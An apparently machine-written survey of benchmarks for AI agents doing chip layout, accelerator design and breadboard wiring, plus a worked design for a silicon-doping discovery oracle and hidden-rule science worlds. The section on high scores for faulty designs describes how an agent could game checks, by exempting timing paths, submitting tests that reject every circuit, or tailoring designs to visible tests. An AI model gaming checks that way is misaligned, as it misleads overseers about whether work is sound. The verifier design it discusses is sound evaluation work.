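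The effect was larger on whole layouts. The ten designs range from a lift controller with 176 cells to an AI accelerator with about 1.5 million. With manuals alone, the agent didn't produce a sound power network, an early stage of layout, for any of them. With the skill packs, it took all ten through to the final stage of routing. Six finished with no broken design rules and every signal on time. The three largest, each with more than 250,000 cells, had 19, 85 and 125 design-rule violations. The remaining design, a serial-port controller with 368 cells, broke no rules but missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds. Nobody ran the layout-versus-schematic check on the ten layouts, so even the six good ones could contain a wire that goes to the wrong gate.

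The PDAGENT-BENCH and OpenLayout papers have the same first author and report the same figures for all ten layouts, down to a thousandth of a nanosecond, but one paper attributes them to GPT-5 mini and the other to Gemini 3.1 Pro. One attribution may be a mistake. If both are right, the results depend almost entirely on the skill packs rather than the choice of model, even though GPT-5 mini gets only 13.3% of Innovus commands right by itself. Either way, the ten layouts are evidence of what the packs make possible, but provide little evidence about any particular model.

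A score on single commands poorly predicts success on a whole layout. A full layout took 53 exchanges with the software on average. If each exchange were one command, an agent that gets 80% of commands right and never corrects itself would finish about once in 137,000 tries. So an agent that finishes must be recovering from its errors, and single-command tests don't measure recovery. Retrying blindly isn't enough either. If errors were independent, an agent with a 60% success rate would succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time. With manuals, Gemini's rate over five attempts was only 65.6%, so it mostly failed the same problems repeatedly. OpenLayout's debugging agent reads the error message, looks up a remedy in the skill pack, and can return to an earlier stage if the remedy fails.

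Some models are also better at parts of the job than their command scores suggest. Li, Chen and colleagues asked a small vision-language model to position a chip's macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories), using pictures of the chip and engineers' written advice. Its placements matched or beat those of specialised programs on timing but took up more area.

The final repairs are harder, because fixing one problem can create another. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) describes 145 tasks in which agents fix design-rule violations or meet targets for power, speed and area. When a task had several targets, some models got negative scores because they improved the failing measure but let the others get worse.

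### Small circuits and full-size ones

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer comparison between small and large versions of the same job, at an earlier stage of design where engineers describe what a circuit does. It asked agents to write these descriptions for AI accelerators, circuits that run a language model and produce its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, in 9,136 attempts. After an agent submits a design, ordinary software does all the layout, placing and routing the design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring can be configured after manufacture.

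An accelerator stores values at each step and uses them later, so a mistake may not affect the output right away. For example, if a circuit saves the same result twice because the next part of the circuit was busy, it still produces the right token at that step. The mistake shows up only some steps later, when the circuit uses the extra entry. The verifier therefore compares both the stored values and the output with those of a reference program.

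Agents built a correct miniature accelerator with four layers in 80.5% of attempts when it had to run for one step, and in 71.1% when it had to run for eight. Their success rate was between 26.0% and 39.5% on four full-size accelerators that had to run for 32 steps. Agents did better when they could adapt a working design, with success rates between 47.7% and 78.9%. Across all 12 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded most often, at 61.2%, and Fable 5.1 least often, at 48.3%.

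Results on the miniature version didn't predict which agent would do best on the full-size ones. GPT-6 Astra had the most successes on the single-step miniature (28 out of 32), but the fewest on three of the four full-size accelerators (3 out of 24, 5 out of 24 and 9 out of 64) and the most on the fourth (29 out of 64). The four agents each had between 24 and 28 successes on the miniature, so their order there may be due to chance, and a small task that every agent can do is little help in choosing one for a large task.

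A design can also fail even when its parts pass their own tests. Wang and colleagues built a reference accelerator for a 64-layer model, and every test of its individual operations and layers passed. The assembled design still failed 18 of its 1,400 tests, and two later revisions reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

Feedback affected the results as much as size did. In one experiment, the same agents attempted the same 96 problems with three kinds of error report. When the report showed only that the output was wrong, 144 of 384 attempts succeeded. When it added that some stored value was wrong, 208 succeeded, and when it identified the first wrong value, 295 did. The agents' working time per successful design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. A low score on a hardware test may therefore reflect unhelpful error messages, and the same agent might perform much better for engineers with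 better debugging tools.

*CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents perform when separate design stages are combined into one job. An agent gets three tasks on the same circuit: writing a circuit description from a specification, turning a correct but slow description into a layout, and going all the way from specification to layout. An agent that can do the first two but not the third probably has trouble coordinating the stages. For example, it may keep adjusting the routing when the circuit itself is too slow. Such mistakes use up a limited budget. The tightest budget allows 40 simulations, ten runs of synthesis or timing analysis, and three full place-and-route runs within four hours. The score depends on how early the agent makes progress as well as on its final result.

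Zhou and colleagues haven't yet run this comparison, but they have results from a set of ten pilot tasks. Two of these use the same circuit, which passes data between a narrow connection and a wide one. In one task, all three agents repaired two faults in the circuit, twice each. In the other, they had to write a test program that would catch 17 hidden faults. GPT-5.6 caught all 17 in under 11 minutes. An agent built on a model called Big-Pickle caught one, and another built on DeepSeek-V4 wrote a program that rejected even the correct circuit. Each agent attempted this task only once, so the results don't rank them reliably. They do suggest that repairing a known fault is much easier than making sure that no faults remain, which engineers have to do before they send a chip to the factory.

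Some of the pilot tasks were too easy. In one, the agent had to make a small processor run faster, and a clock speed of 120 MHz earned full marks. GPT-5.6 reached 181.7 MHz, while the researchers' own solution reached 99.0 MHz. The score couldn't show how far ahead the agent was. The adder task had the same ceiling problem.

### Breadboards

A breadboard is a plastic board with rows of connected holes, on which students build circuits without soldering. Breadboard tasks are cheap to run, and they test layout because a model can identify which parts to connect and still plug them in wrongly. *PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) gives a model the description and program code for one of 50 school projects, such as a traffic light. In one task, the model lists the connections between the parts. In another, it specifies where every part and wire goes on the board. A simulator then runs the program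 on the circuit.

All 13 models did worse on the physical layout than on the list of connections. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.0% on the list and 45.2% on the breadboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.6% on the list but only 13.6% on the breadboard, so a good score on the logical design does not reliably indicate a good score on the physical one. Part of the gap arises because the breadboard version has more connections to get wrong. In the hardest projects it has 35, compared with about 16 on the list. The most common mistake was a pin conflict, in which connections clash on the breadboard.

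All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. The older models also improved when they were shown their errors. With up to five rounds of error reports, o3-mini's average over all the benchmark's tasks rose from 61.7% to 76.5%. More realistic circuit boards remain hard even for somewhat newer models. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on designing the connections for 300 real boards, without any physical layout, and the best model passed 8.15%.

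### High scores for faulty designs

An agent can meet a timing target by changing the timing constraints instead of making the circuit faster. Timing software checks only the paths it is configured to check. In the 4-bit adder, an agent could mark the nine-gate carry path as exempt, and the software would report no late signals even though the carry would arrive no sooner. CLOSER-Bench lets agents edit the timing constraints in its layout tasks because engineers sometimes need to correct them. Its verifier therefore looks for paths that have no constraint and rebuilds the design with clean copies of the scripts. Zhou and colleagues do not report any agent trying this in the pilot.

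A test program that rejects every circuit would catch all 17 hidden faults, so the verifier also runs the program on a correct circuit. The DeepSeek agent's program failed that check and scored zero. The failure was probably a mistake and not a trick, but without the check the program could have earned credit for catching faults.

An agent can also game a speed test by changing what the circuit does. *TicTacBench* (2026) has 30 tasks in which agents rewrite circuits whose signals arrive too late. The verifier checks that the new circuit is logically equivalent to the old one and takes its timing from a full layout. The agent can make only a limited number of quick estimates before layout. Such estimates can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. In one part of AIChipBench, agents had to make a correct accelerator at least 5% faster with hardly any extra area. Of 1,536 attempts, 569 met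 the target according to the estimate. After place-and-route, 74 of those no longer met it, and 33 that had missed it in the estimate did.

In PCEVAL, some models produced circuit layouts that passed simulation but could not be built. These layouts contained what Song and colleagues call breadboard bypasses, connections that work in the simulator but ignore how a breadboard is wired. Gemini 2.0 Flash made an average of 2.73 per layout, and o3-mini made almost none. A separate wiring check rejects these layouts, and several models would have scored noticeably higher without it.

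An agent with full access to test results may also tailor a circuit to them, and most benchmarks of this kind have no way to detect it, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026). ICLayout-Bench may have this weakness because an agent can run the full evaluation while it works. Repeating the evaluation at the end prevents tampering with the results, but an agent could still tune a layout to those particular simulations.

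AIChipBench uses hidden tests as well as public ones. In 148 attempts, the design passed every public test but failed the final evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted one that passed all 1,384 of the checks it could see, but failed six when the verifier also looked at stored values and failed one of 96 hidden tests. The hidden tests also missed errors. Wang and colleagues ran 69 designs that had passed everything on new inputs, sometimes with memory delays or a reset partway through, and 45 of them made an error within the original 32 steps.

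## Inferring doping from a chemistry oracle, step by step

Unlike the adder task, the doping task makes the agent discover the rules by experiment. The behavior of impurities in real silicon helps explain what the agent has to work out.

### Donors, acceptors, electrons and holes

A silicon atom has four outer electrons and shares them with its neighbours, so in a pure crystal nearly every outer electron belongs to a bond and few can carry current. A phosphorus atom has five outer electrons. When it replaces a silicon atom, four of them form bonds and the fifth comes loose at room temperature, so phosphorus is called a donor. A boron atom has only three outer electrons, which leaves one bond an electron short. An electron from a nearby bond can fill that gap, leaving a new gap where it came from. The gap, called a hole, moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Boron is called an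 acceptor because it accepts an electron. Silicon with more free electrons than holes is n-type, and silicon with more holes is p-type.

Resistivity measures how strongly a material opposes a current, whatever the size and shape of the sample. It depends on how many carriers (free electrons and holes) there are and how easily they move:

ρ = 1/(q(nμₙ + pμₚ))

Here n and p are the numbers of electrons and holes per cubic centimetre, and q is the size of an electron's charge, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The mobilities μₙ and μₚ are the drift speeds of electrons and holes per unit of electric field.

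Suppose we add 10¹⁶ phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre. Silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms in that volume, so this replaces one atom in five million. Each phosphorus atom frees one electron, there are hardly any holes, and the electron mobility is about 1,180 square centimetres per volt-second. The formula gives a resistivity of 0.53 ohm-centimetres (Ω·cm). *The Relationship Between Resistivity and Dopant Density for Phosphorus- and Boron-Doped Silicon* (National Bureau of Standards, 1981) reports a measurement of 0.49 Ω·cm for a wafer with slightly more phosphorus, which agrees well. For perfectly pure silicon, MSOE's *Silicon Crystal Structure*, a set of engineering lecture slides, gives 340,000 Ω·cm, so replacing one atom in five million lowers the resistivity by a factor of more than 600,000. No real crystal is that pure, and according to Kiel University, even very careful growers reach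 only about 1,000 Ω·cm.

Measuring the Hall effect shows whether the carriers are electrons or holes, which resistivity doesn't. The experimenter passes a current along the sample and applies a magnetic field at right angles to it. The field pushes the carriers towards one side, where their charge builds up and produces a small voltage across the sample. *The Hall Effect*, from the American standards institute NIST, explains that electrons and holes drift to the same side but have opposite charges, so the voltage is negative for n-type material and positive for p-type. Multiplying the voltage by the sample's thickness and dividing by the current and the field gives the Hall coefficient, R_H, which is about −1/(qn) for electrons and +1/(qp) for holes. The phosphorus-doped sample above has a Hall coefficient of about −624 cubic centimetres per coulomb.

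NIST (2005) notes that before Edwin Hall discovered the Hall effect in 1879, electrical measurements gave only the product of carrier density and mobility. A sample with many slow carriers could therefore look the same as one with few fast ones. The Hall coefficient gives the density separately, and dividing the coefficient's magnitude by the resistivity gives the mobility.

### How Bell Labs discovered doping

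The doping task is a simplified version of a discovery at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1940. Russell Ohl, an electrochemist there, was looking for better radio detectors and had found silicon the most sensitive of more than 100 materials. Two metallurgists, Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer, melted purified silicon for him. According to *The origins of the pn junction* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997), current flowed easily from a metal contact into the silicon in some ingots but only in the opposite direction in others, and nobody could predict which kind of ingot a melt would produce.

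One rod behaved so erratically that the physicist Joseph Becker sent it back without a usable measurement. On 23 February 1940, Ohl noticed that light from a desk lamp changed the current through it. The rod turned out to contain a boundary between the two kinds of silicon, which Ohl and Scaff named p-type and n-type.

Scaff suspected that impurities made silicon p-type or n-type. In Hoddeson's interview *Jack Scaff* (1975), he recalled that his colleague Walter Brattain thought the idea was crazy. Brattain knew copper oxide, a semiconductor whose behaviour depends on whether it has slightly too much or too little oxygen, but silicon is a single element. Scaff was right, and the metallurgists later detected traces of boron in p-type silicon. They linked n-type silicon to phosphorus by smell. When they broke the ingots out of their quartz tubes, Theuerer recognised the odour of phosphine,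 a gas containing phosphorus, although there was far too little phosphorus for the laboratory's instruments to detect. During the war, Scaff's team used this knowledge to make radar detectors, measuring each new batch of silicon and adding milligrams of a boron alloy to bring its resistivity into the right range.

The test starts after most of this work is done. Its agent gets a list of suspected impurities and two reliable instruments, whereas the Bell Labs team first had to suspect that impurities mattered. Two of the team's best clues were a smell and a rod that nobody could measure properly, and an oracle that returns two numbers per sample can't provide either. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can sort a list of suspected impurities, which is only the last part of the discovery.

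### A possible oracle

Suppose the test has four impurities, labelled A to D, and the agent can make up to eight samples. For each sample, the agent chooses how much of each impurity to add and what temperature to heat the material to afterwards. The oracle returns one resistivity and one Hall coefficient, both with random noise. At the end, the agent classifies each impurity as a donor, an acceptor or inactive, and predicts the resistivity of a mixture it has not made.

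The oracle first works out how many of the added atoms are active. Heating helps impurity atoms move into places where they replace silicon atoms, and atoms stuck between those places usually contribute no carrier. It then calculates the net doping:

net doping = Σ sᵢaᵢcᵢ

For each impurity, c is the amount added, a is the fraction that is active after heating, and s is +1 for a donor, −1 for an acceptor and 0 for an inactive impurity. Acceptors are subtracted because free electrons from donors fill the holes that acceptors create. A positive result is the number of electrons left over, and the size of a negative result is the number of holes left over. Next, the oracle lowers the mobility according to the total number of active impurity atoms, because donors and acceptors are both charged and deflect passing carriers. Finally, it calculates the two readings and adds the noise.

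Noise with a standard deviation of 3% would be reasonable. The National Bureau of Standards estimated an error of about 1% for resistivity in its test structures, and less than 3% for the samples of phosphorus-doped silicon on which it measured the Hall effect. NIST advises investigating if readings that ought to match differ by more than 5%, and preferably if they differ by more than 3%. Measurements can also have systematic errors, which repetition doesn't reduce. For boron-doped silicon, the Bureau's hole densities could be wrong by up to 15% because nobody knew exactly how to convert a Hall coefficient into a hole density. A more realistic oracle would include a similar systematic error, drawn at random for each attempt and then kept fixed.

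The heat treatment makes it harder to classify an impurity as inactive. An impurity that has no effect after mild heating may be a strong donor after hotter treatment. Oxygen is normally inactive in silicon, but it forms donors if the crystal stays at around 450 °C for hours, and hotter treatment destroys those donors. The test designer therefore has to define "inactive", for example as having no effect at any temperature the agent may choose. Under that definition, an agent that has tried only one temperature can't be sure an impurity is inactive.

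The final prediction tests whether the agent understands more than the labels. Suppose A is a donor, C is an acceptor, and the mixture contains 2 × 10¹⁶ atoms of A and 5 × 10¹⁵ of C per cubic centimetre. If the material behaves like silicon, subtracting C from A leaves 1.5 × 10¹⁶ electrons per cubic centimetre, and the resistivity is about 0.40 Ω·cm. An agent with all four labels right could still predict about 0.29, either by forgetting to subtract or by subtracting correctly but using the mobility of nearly pure silicon. The verifier should compare the prediction with the oracle's value before noise is added, as ARIA does in its material-mixing problem, because noise could otherwise make a correct agent fail.

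### Choosing the samples

Each of the four impurities can be one of three types, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible classifications. In an ideal case, one sample is enough to classify all four impurities, whereas testing them one at a time takes four samples.

The method relies on adding the impurities in the ratio 1:3:9:27. If the unit is 10¹⁵ atoms per cubic centimetre, a Hall coefficient of about −329 corresponds to 19 units of electrons, and only one classification of the impurities gives that result.

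| Impurity | Amount added | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Donor | +1 |
| B | 3 | Inactive | 0 |
| C | 9 | Acceptor | −9 |
| D | 27 | Donor | +27 |
| Total | 40 | | +19 |

So A and D are donors, C is an acceptor and B is inactive. The method works because each amount is more than twice the sum of all the smaller ones. A, B and C together contribute between −13 and +13 units, so the total lies between +14 and +40 if D is a donor, between −13 and +13 if it is inactive, and between −40 and −14 if it is an acceptor. The agent determines D's type from the total, subtracts D's contribution, and repeats the process for C, then B, then A. The 81 possible classifications give 81 different totals, one for every whole number from −40 to +40.

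This is an illustration, not a laboratory method. It assumes that every added atom is active, that each active atom supplies exactly one carrier, and that the impurities don't affect one another. Real impurities can violate all three. For example, hydrogen can attach next to a boron atom in silicon and stop it from acting as an acceptor. The scheme also assumes that the agent adds exactly the amounts it intends.

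Noise alone makes this method unreliable. With 3% noise, readings of a true total of 19 have a standard deviation of 0.57 units, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong total about 38% of the time. A total of 20 would mean 27 − 9 + 3 − 1, which makes B a donor and A an acceptor, so an error of one unit makes two of the four labels wrong. Averaging nine readings would reduce the risk to under 1%, but that takes more samples than the budget allows. Averaging also can't correct a mistake in the amounts. If the sample contains 5% too much of D, the total is off by 1.35 units, which is more than A contributes.

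Mixing only two at a time works much better. The agent can test A and B together in the ratio 1:3, and then C and D in the same ratio, which takes two samples instead of four. The totals then run only from −4 to +4, so noise of 3% amounts to at most 0.12 units. An error has to reach half a unit to change a label, which would happen less than once in 10,000 readings.

Testing one impurity at a time still has the advantage of working even if some of the atoms are inactive. Suppose the agent adds one unit of A and three of B and finds two units of electrons. B may be a donor and A an acceptor, or A may be inactive and a third of the B atoms may have failed to activate. A sample containing only B avoids this ambiguity, since any electrons must come from B. With eight samples, a sensible agent might test each of the four impurities separately and save the other four samples for a different temperature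 and a mixture or two. It needs some of those for the final prediction anyway, because one well-chosen mixture can determine all four labels but gives the mobility at only one level of doping.

Mixing helps more when there are many candidate impurities. If only one of 20 is active, the agent can add ten of them to one sample, see whether it conducts, and keep halving the group that contains the active one. This takes at most five samples instead of up to 20. But if more than one is active and the first ten include a donor and an acceptor in equal amounts, the sample will hardly conduct, and the agent may wrongly dismiss all ten.

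### When donors and acceptors cancel

Engineers call this cancellation "compensation", and it can make very different samples look alike. Suppose one sample of silicon contains 10¹⁴ phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre. Another contains 1.01 × 10¹⁶ phosphorus atoms and 10¹⁶ boron atoms per cubic centimetre, about 200 times as many impurities. Both have 10¹⁴ free electrons per cubic centimetre. If mobility depends on the total number of charged impurities, the first has a resistivity of about 43 Ω·cm and the second about 57 Ω·cm. An agent given only the second resistivity can't tell that the sample contains so many impurities, because silicon with about 7.5 × 10¹³ phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre and no boron has the same resistivity.

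Adding the Hall coefficient helps. It is about −62,000 for both of the original samples, so the agent learns that they have the same number of electrons. Dividing it by resistivity gives a mobility of about 1,450 for the first sample and 1,085 for the second, a 25% gap that is easy to detect with 3% noise in each reading. The National Bureau of Standards used the same clue when it excluded wafers with unusually low mobility so that its curves would represent material with little compensation. But the clue works only if the agent knows what the mobility should be. It can recall the figure for silicon, but for an unfamiliar material it would have to use some of its samples to measure it, and noise would still hide slight compensation.

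Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if the available experiments could, with enough data, determine it. Because of compensation, a test designer can easily ask about a quantity that isn't identifiable. Suppose the oracle used a constant mobility, to keep the program simple, and the starting material was one of the two samples above. Anything the agent added would change the net doping by the same amount in either sample, so the readings would be the same too, and no number of experiments could reveal how much boron the material contained. A question about the boron would penalise every agent equally, however well it reasoned, but a question about the resistivity of a new mixture would still be fair.

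Hidden impurities in the starting material can also cause avoidable mistakes. Suppose the material contains 10¹⁵ donors per cubic centimetre and an agent adds the same amount of an acceptor. The result hardly conducts, so if the agent assumed the starting material was pure, it would call the acceptor inactive. Measuring an untreated sample first would prevent this. So would testing the acceptor in two different amounts, since the larger would leave a surplus of holes.

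The Hall reading itself becomes misleading when the cancellation is almost exact. As ASTM (2016), a standards body, notes in its test method, the measurement is easiest to interpret when one type of carrier dominates. With both present, the formula is

R_H = (pμₚ² − nμₙ²)/(q(pμₚ + nμₙ)²)

Electrons in lightly doped silicon are about three times as mobile as holes. The formula for the Hall coefficient squares the mobilities, so the coefficient stays negative until holes outnumber electrons by about nine to one. An agent that assumes the sign shows which carrier is more numerous would label a p-type sample n-type if it had more holes than electrons but fewer than about nine times as many. In silicon at room temperature this happens only when donors and acceptors balance almost perfectly, but a designer could invent a material in which it happens often.

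Before using the test, the designer can check it with a scripted solver, a hand-written program that follows the intended reasoning. The solver should attempt all 81 classifications many times, with fresh noise and the same budget that agents get. If it often fails on some of them, an agent's failures there may reflect the test more than the agent. If it succeeds, the problem may still be hard, because the solver's author already knew what kind of rule to look for.

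### Real elements or invented ones

If the test calls its impurities phosphorus and boron, a language model can classify them without running an experiment. It can recall from introductory textbooks that elements in the fifth column of the periodic table, such as phosphorus and arsenic, are donors in silicon, and that elements in the third column, such as boron and aluminium, are acceptors. The labels would then test the model's memory, and only the prediction would require work.

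One solution is to keep the real chemistry but hide the names. *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 real substances. The agent learns what an unlabelled sample looks like and has ten rounds to identify it by asking for tests in plain language. Knowledge of chemistry helps, but the agent also has to gather evidence to apply it to. The best of eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified 67.3% of the substances and the weakest, Kimi K3, 23.8%. On average, 42.5% of the errors were premature conclusions, and 37.3% were answers that contradicted the evidence. Carrying out valid experiments wasn't enough. Kimi K3 followed the laboratory's rules more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash but identified fewer than half as many substances.

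The same approach would suit the doping task. The oracle would use measured data for phosphorus but call it impurity A. The agent could not identify A from resistivity and Hall readings, because different donors affect them in very similar ways (an older standard curve for n-type silicon combined data for arsenic, antimony and phosphorus). But it could still discover that A is a donor, which is all the test requires. The designer could also check the oracle against real measurements such as the Bureau's.

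The other solution is to invent the chemistry. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated reactor that builds and removes thin films with pulses of gas. The gases had made-up reactions and names such as A and B, so the agents could not have read about them. The researchers also shuffled the order of the chemicals in case it contained clues.

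Invented chemistry makes the task less realistic. Nobody can compare an imaginary element with a laboratory measurement, and the agent doesn't know what a normal result looks like. In one of Werbrouck and colleagues' experiments, agents overlooked a slow reaction until the prompt included the typical weight of a single layer. A human engineer would usually know a figure like that, so a low score in an invented world may understate what the agent could do with familiar materials.

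But familiar knowledge can mislead. Brattain's experience with copper oxide made him doubt the correct explanation for silicon. Werbrouck and colleagues similarly argue that ignoring or questioning prior knowledge may lead to more original experiments. Renaming the elements doesn't test whether an agent can find an unfamiliar rule, because it can still rely on what it remembers about donors, acceptors and the Hall effect. To test that, the designer has to change the physics too. For example, two impurities might produce carriers only when both are present, so testing them one at a time would make both look inactive.

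The best choice depends on what the score is for. An engineer developing a chip-making process should know that phosphorus is a donor, so an agent that saves samples by remembering this is doing the job well. But if the score is meant to measure discovery, remembering it is a shortcut. To separate recall from discovery, a designer could run three versions with the same budget: real names, hidden names, and hidden names with one changed law. A large drop in score from the first to the second would suggest that the agent relied on facts about particular elements. A further drop in the third would suggest that it relied on textbook physics, although the designer would first need to check with a scripted solver that the changed law wasn't just harder to find.

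## What agents discover in simulated worlds with hidden rules

The published test most like the doping problem is the simulated reactor that Werbrouck and colleagues built at the University of Missouri. It is a hidden-rule world, a simulation with invented laws that an agent must discover by experiment. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, opens and closes valves that send gases A and B through a heated tube, and it chooses the temperatures. It has two sensors, one for pressure and one for the mass of material on a surface halfway along the tube. The agent's only task is to write general statements about what the gases do.

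In the simplest version, A reacts only with a surface that B has treated, and B only with a surface that A has treated. Each reaction stops when it has used up the available surface. Chip factories use this self-limiting growth to build films one layer at a time. An agent can detect it by finding that a longer pulse of gas adds no more mass. When the reactions were fast, half a second of gas was enough to cover the surface, and the agents discovered self-limiting growth in all three runs. They also had time left in their simulated hour to try other temperatures.

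The researchers then slowed one reaction by a factor of four and made B harder to vaporise. To see the full effect, an agent now had to heat B from 300 to 550 kelvin and leave its valve open for at least 40 seconds. Three agents failed to discover this in an hour, and three more failed in two hours. All six described the growth as weak and continuous. That description fit the short pulses they had tried, much as "inactive" fits an impurity that an agent has heated only mildly.

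For three further runs, the prompt added that a single layer typically weighs between 10 and 50 nanograms per square centimetre, so an agent could tell that a tiny gain in mass meant an unfinished layer. One agent worked out that the reaction was very slow and got it to finish. Another got more growth by heating the reactor until B fell apart, then wrongly described the result as layer-by-layer growth. The third made no progress. This is weak evidence that the hint helped, because even if it made no difference, the one full success in nine runs would still have been among the three hinted runs a third of the time. Werbrouck and colleagues also suspect that the word "monolayer" in the hint steered agents towards the layer-by-layer answer.

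A version with four gases had more behaviours to discover, including controlled etching, which removes material one layer at a time, and a gas that blocks further growth. The reactions were fast, but none of the three agents described everything. One used gas A to clean the surface between experiments without recognising that it could etch. Another concentrated on etching and never described the basic growth cycle. The designers based the gases on hydrogen fluoride, water, trimethylaluminium and ethanol and modelled the reactions on real ones, so a model that knows thin-film chemistry may have recognised the pattern. Success here is therefore better evidence that an agent can identify known kinds of behaviour than that it can discover new ones.

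### Invented sciences and altered laws

ARIA invented worlds whose laws differ from Earth's to try to prevent models from succeeding by recognizing laws they already know. The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each gives the agent three to six instruments. Every model works inside the same system, Albert. After an initial look around the world, the model proposes several hypotheses, chooses one to test and runs the experiment, repeating this cycle for up to 24 hours. Albert treats these steps as separate roles, each with its own instructions, which often makes it possible to tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a bad choice of experiment or a careless measurement.

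Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier, but none was best everywhere. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two, but Gemini found every relationship in the cause-and-effect world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three rules in any other world. The small gap in the cause-and-effect world could easily be luck, because each result is the best of only three runs. Taking the best run also makes unreliable agents look better than they are. An agent that completely solves a world in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't check how hard they are or whether the instruments are good enough to reveal them.

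*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the exponents or operations in 12 known laws of physics, so that gravity, for example, might weaken with the cube of distance rather than the square. This produces 108 altered laws, each used in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the agent chooses the inputs and reads the law's output directly. In the others, the law is part of a larger system. The agent may see only how an object moves, and has to work out the force using other equations given in the prompt. An answer is correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 75.9%. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the 11 models solved in the easiest and hardest settings.

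| Model | Easy law, alone | Hard law, alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.6% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 4.9% |

These models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, and the pattern is more interesting than the levels. A hard law lowered GPT-5's score by about 3 percentage points and a complex system lowered it by about 17, but the two together lowered it by 50. A designer who tested only one of these difficulties at a time would have badly overestimated GPT-5's score on both together.

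An agent in NewtonBench is told which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes some of that help. In each of its 22 worlds, an agent releases test particles and observes how they move. One world contains invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. Another has three kinds of particle that look the same, and in another the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. The agent gets up to 16 rounds of experiments with noisy readings, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, the program must predict new trajectories with an error below 10% of their natural spread, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert-written rubric. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation.

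Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each, and 50.0% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% with one attempt and 36.4% with five. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, passed only 9.1% with five attempts.

### Correct predictions that fail the test

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the 11 models, but Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency in GPT-5.5 to fit the data without revising its picture of the world. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while Opus 4.7's kept improving up to 16. However, the two models' average explanation scores were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.61. In some worlds, an accurate model could also lose marks for a reason unrelated to its understanding.

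Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, checked whether the permitted experiments could settle every point that the rubrics reward. In two of the 11 public worlds, they could not. The designers had defined the force in these worlds with a fractional Laplacian, a mathematical operator with an adjustable power α. For point particles, the resulting force is exactly

F ∝ 1/r^(3 − 2α)

With α = 0.5, this is an ordinary inverse-square law. A world whose designer had written "inverse-square" would produce the same motion in every experiment, so no experiment can identify which description the designer used. Even so, only answers that name the fractional operator can earn top marks under the rubric. The amount of boron in the doping example is unidentifiable in the same way, and *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) states the same limit for physical laws in general.

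The paper by Wiemann and colleagues includes an example of the problem. In the world with α = 0.5, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the motion almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation a score of 0.5 because the explanation missed the fractional operator. The force in this world fades faster with distance than the 1/r force that is standard in these two-dimensional worlds, but the rubric also describes it as fading unusually slowly. An agent that reported its measurements correctly would therefore contradict the rubric.

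Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at published results for 13 models. In the two faulty worlds, a model's average prediction was accurate enough to pass in 15 cases, and its average explanation fell short in all 15. In the five worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every point, the explanation fell short in five of nine such cases. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time, although 11 of the 15 cases come from a single world. In three other worlds, where an agent could settle some points only by choosing different experiments, the explanation fell short in 14 of 22 such cases.

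The objection is right about these two worlds, but removing them would raise Opus 4.7's pass rate over five attempts only from 50% to 55% at most. In the world with invisible particles, suitable experiments can reveal that something is missing, yet neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden particles in any run. A designer could fix the two faulty worlds by giving full marks to any explanation that predicts the same results as the hidden rules in every permitted experiment.

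### Stopping too soon and never answering

Werbrouck and colleagues also tested agents on a children's game in which aliens refuse to sell anything whose name contains a p or an m. GPT-5 did much better than the other four models, mainly because it asked about many more items. The others found a rule that fitted a few answers and stopped. They did much better when the researchers told them how many questions to ask. In the reactor, such instructions didn't work, so the team added a program that kept prompting the agent to continue until it had used 90% of its time.

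How much persistence an agent needs depends on the rule. About 32% of common English words contain a p or an m, so an agent that asks about random words soon gets a refusal. If the aliens objected only to the letter z, the rule would affect about 1.3% of words, and the agent would need 78 questions on average to get a refusal.

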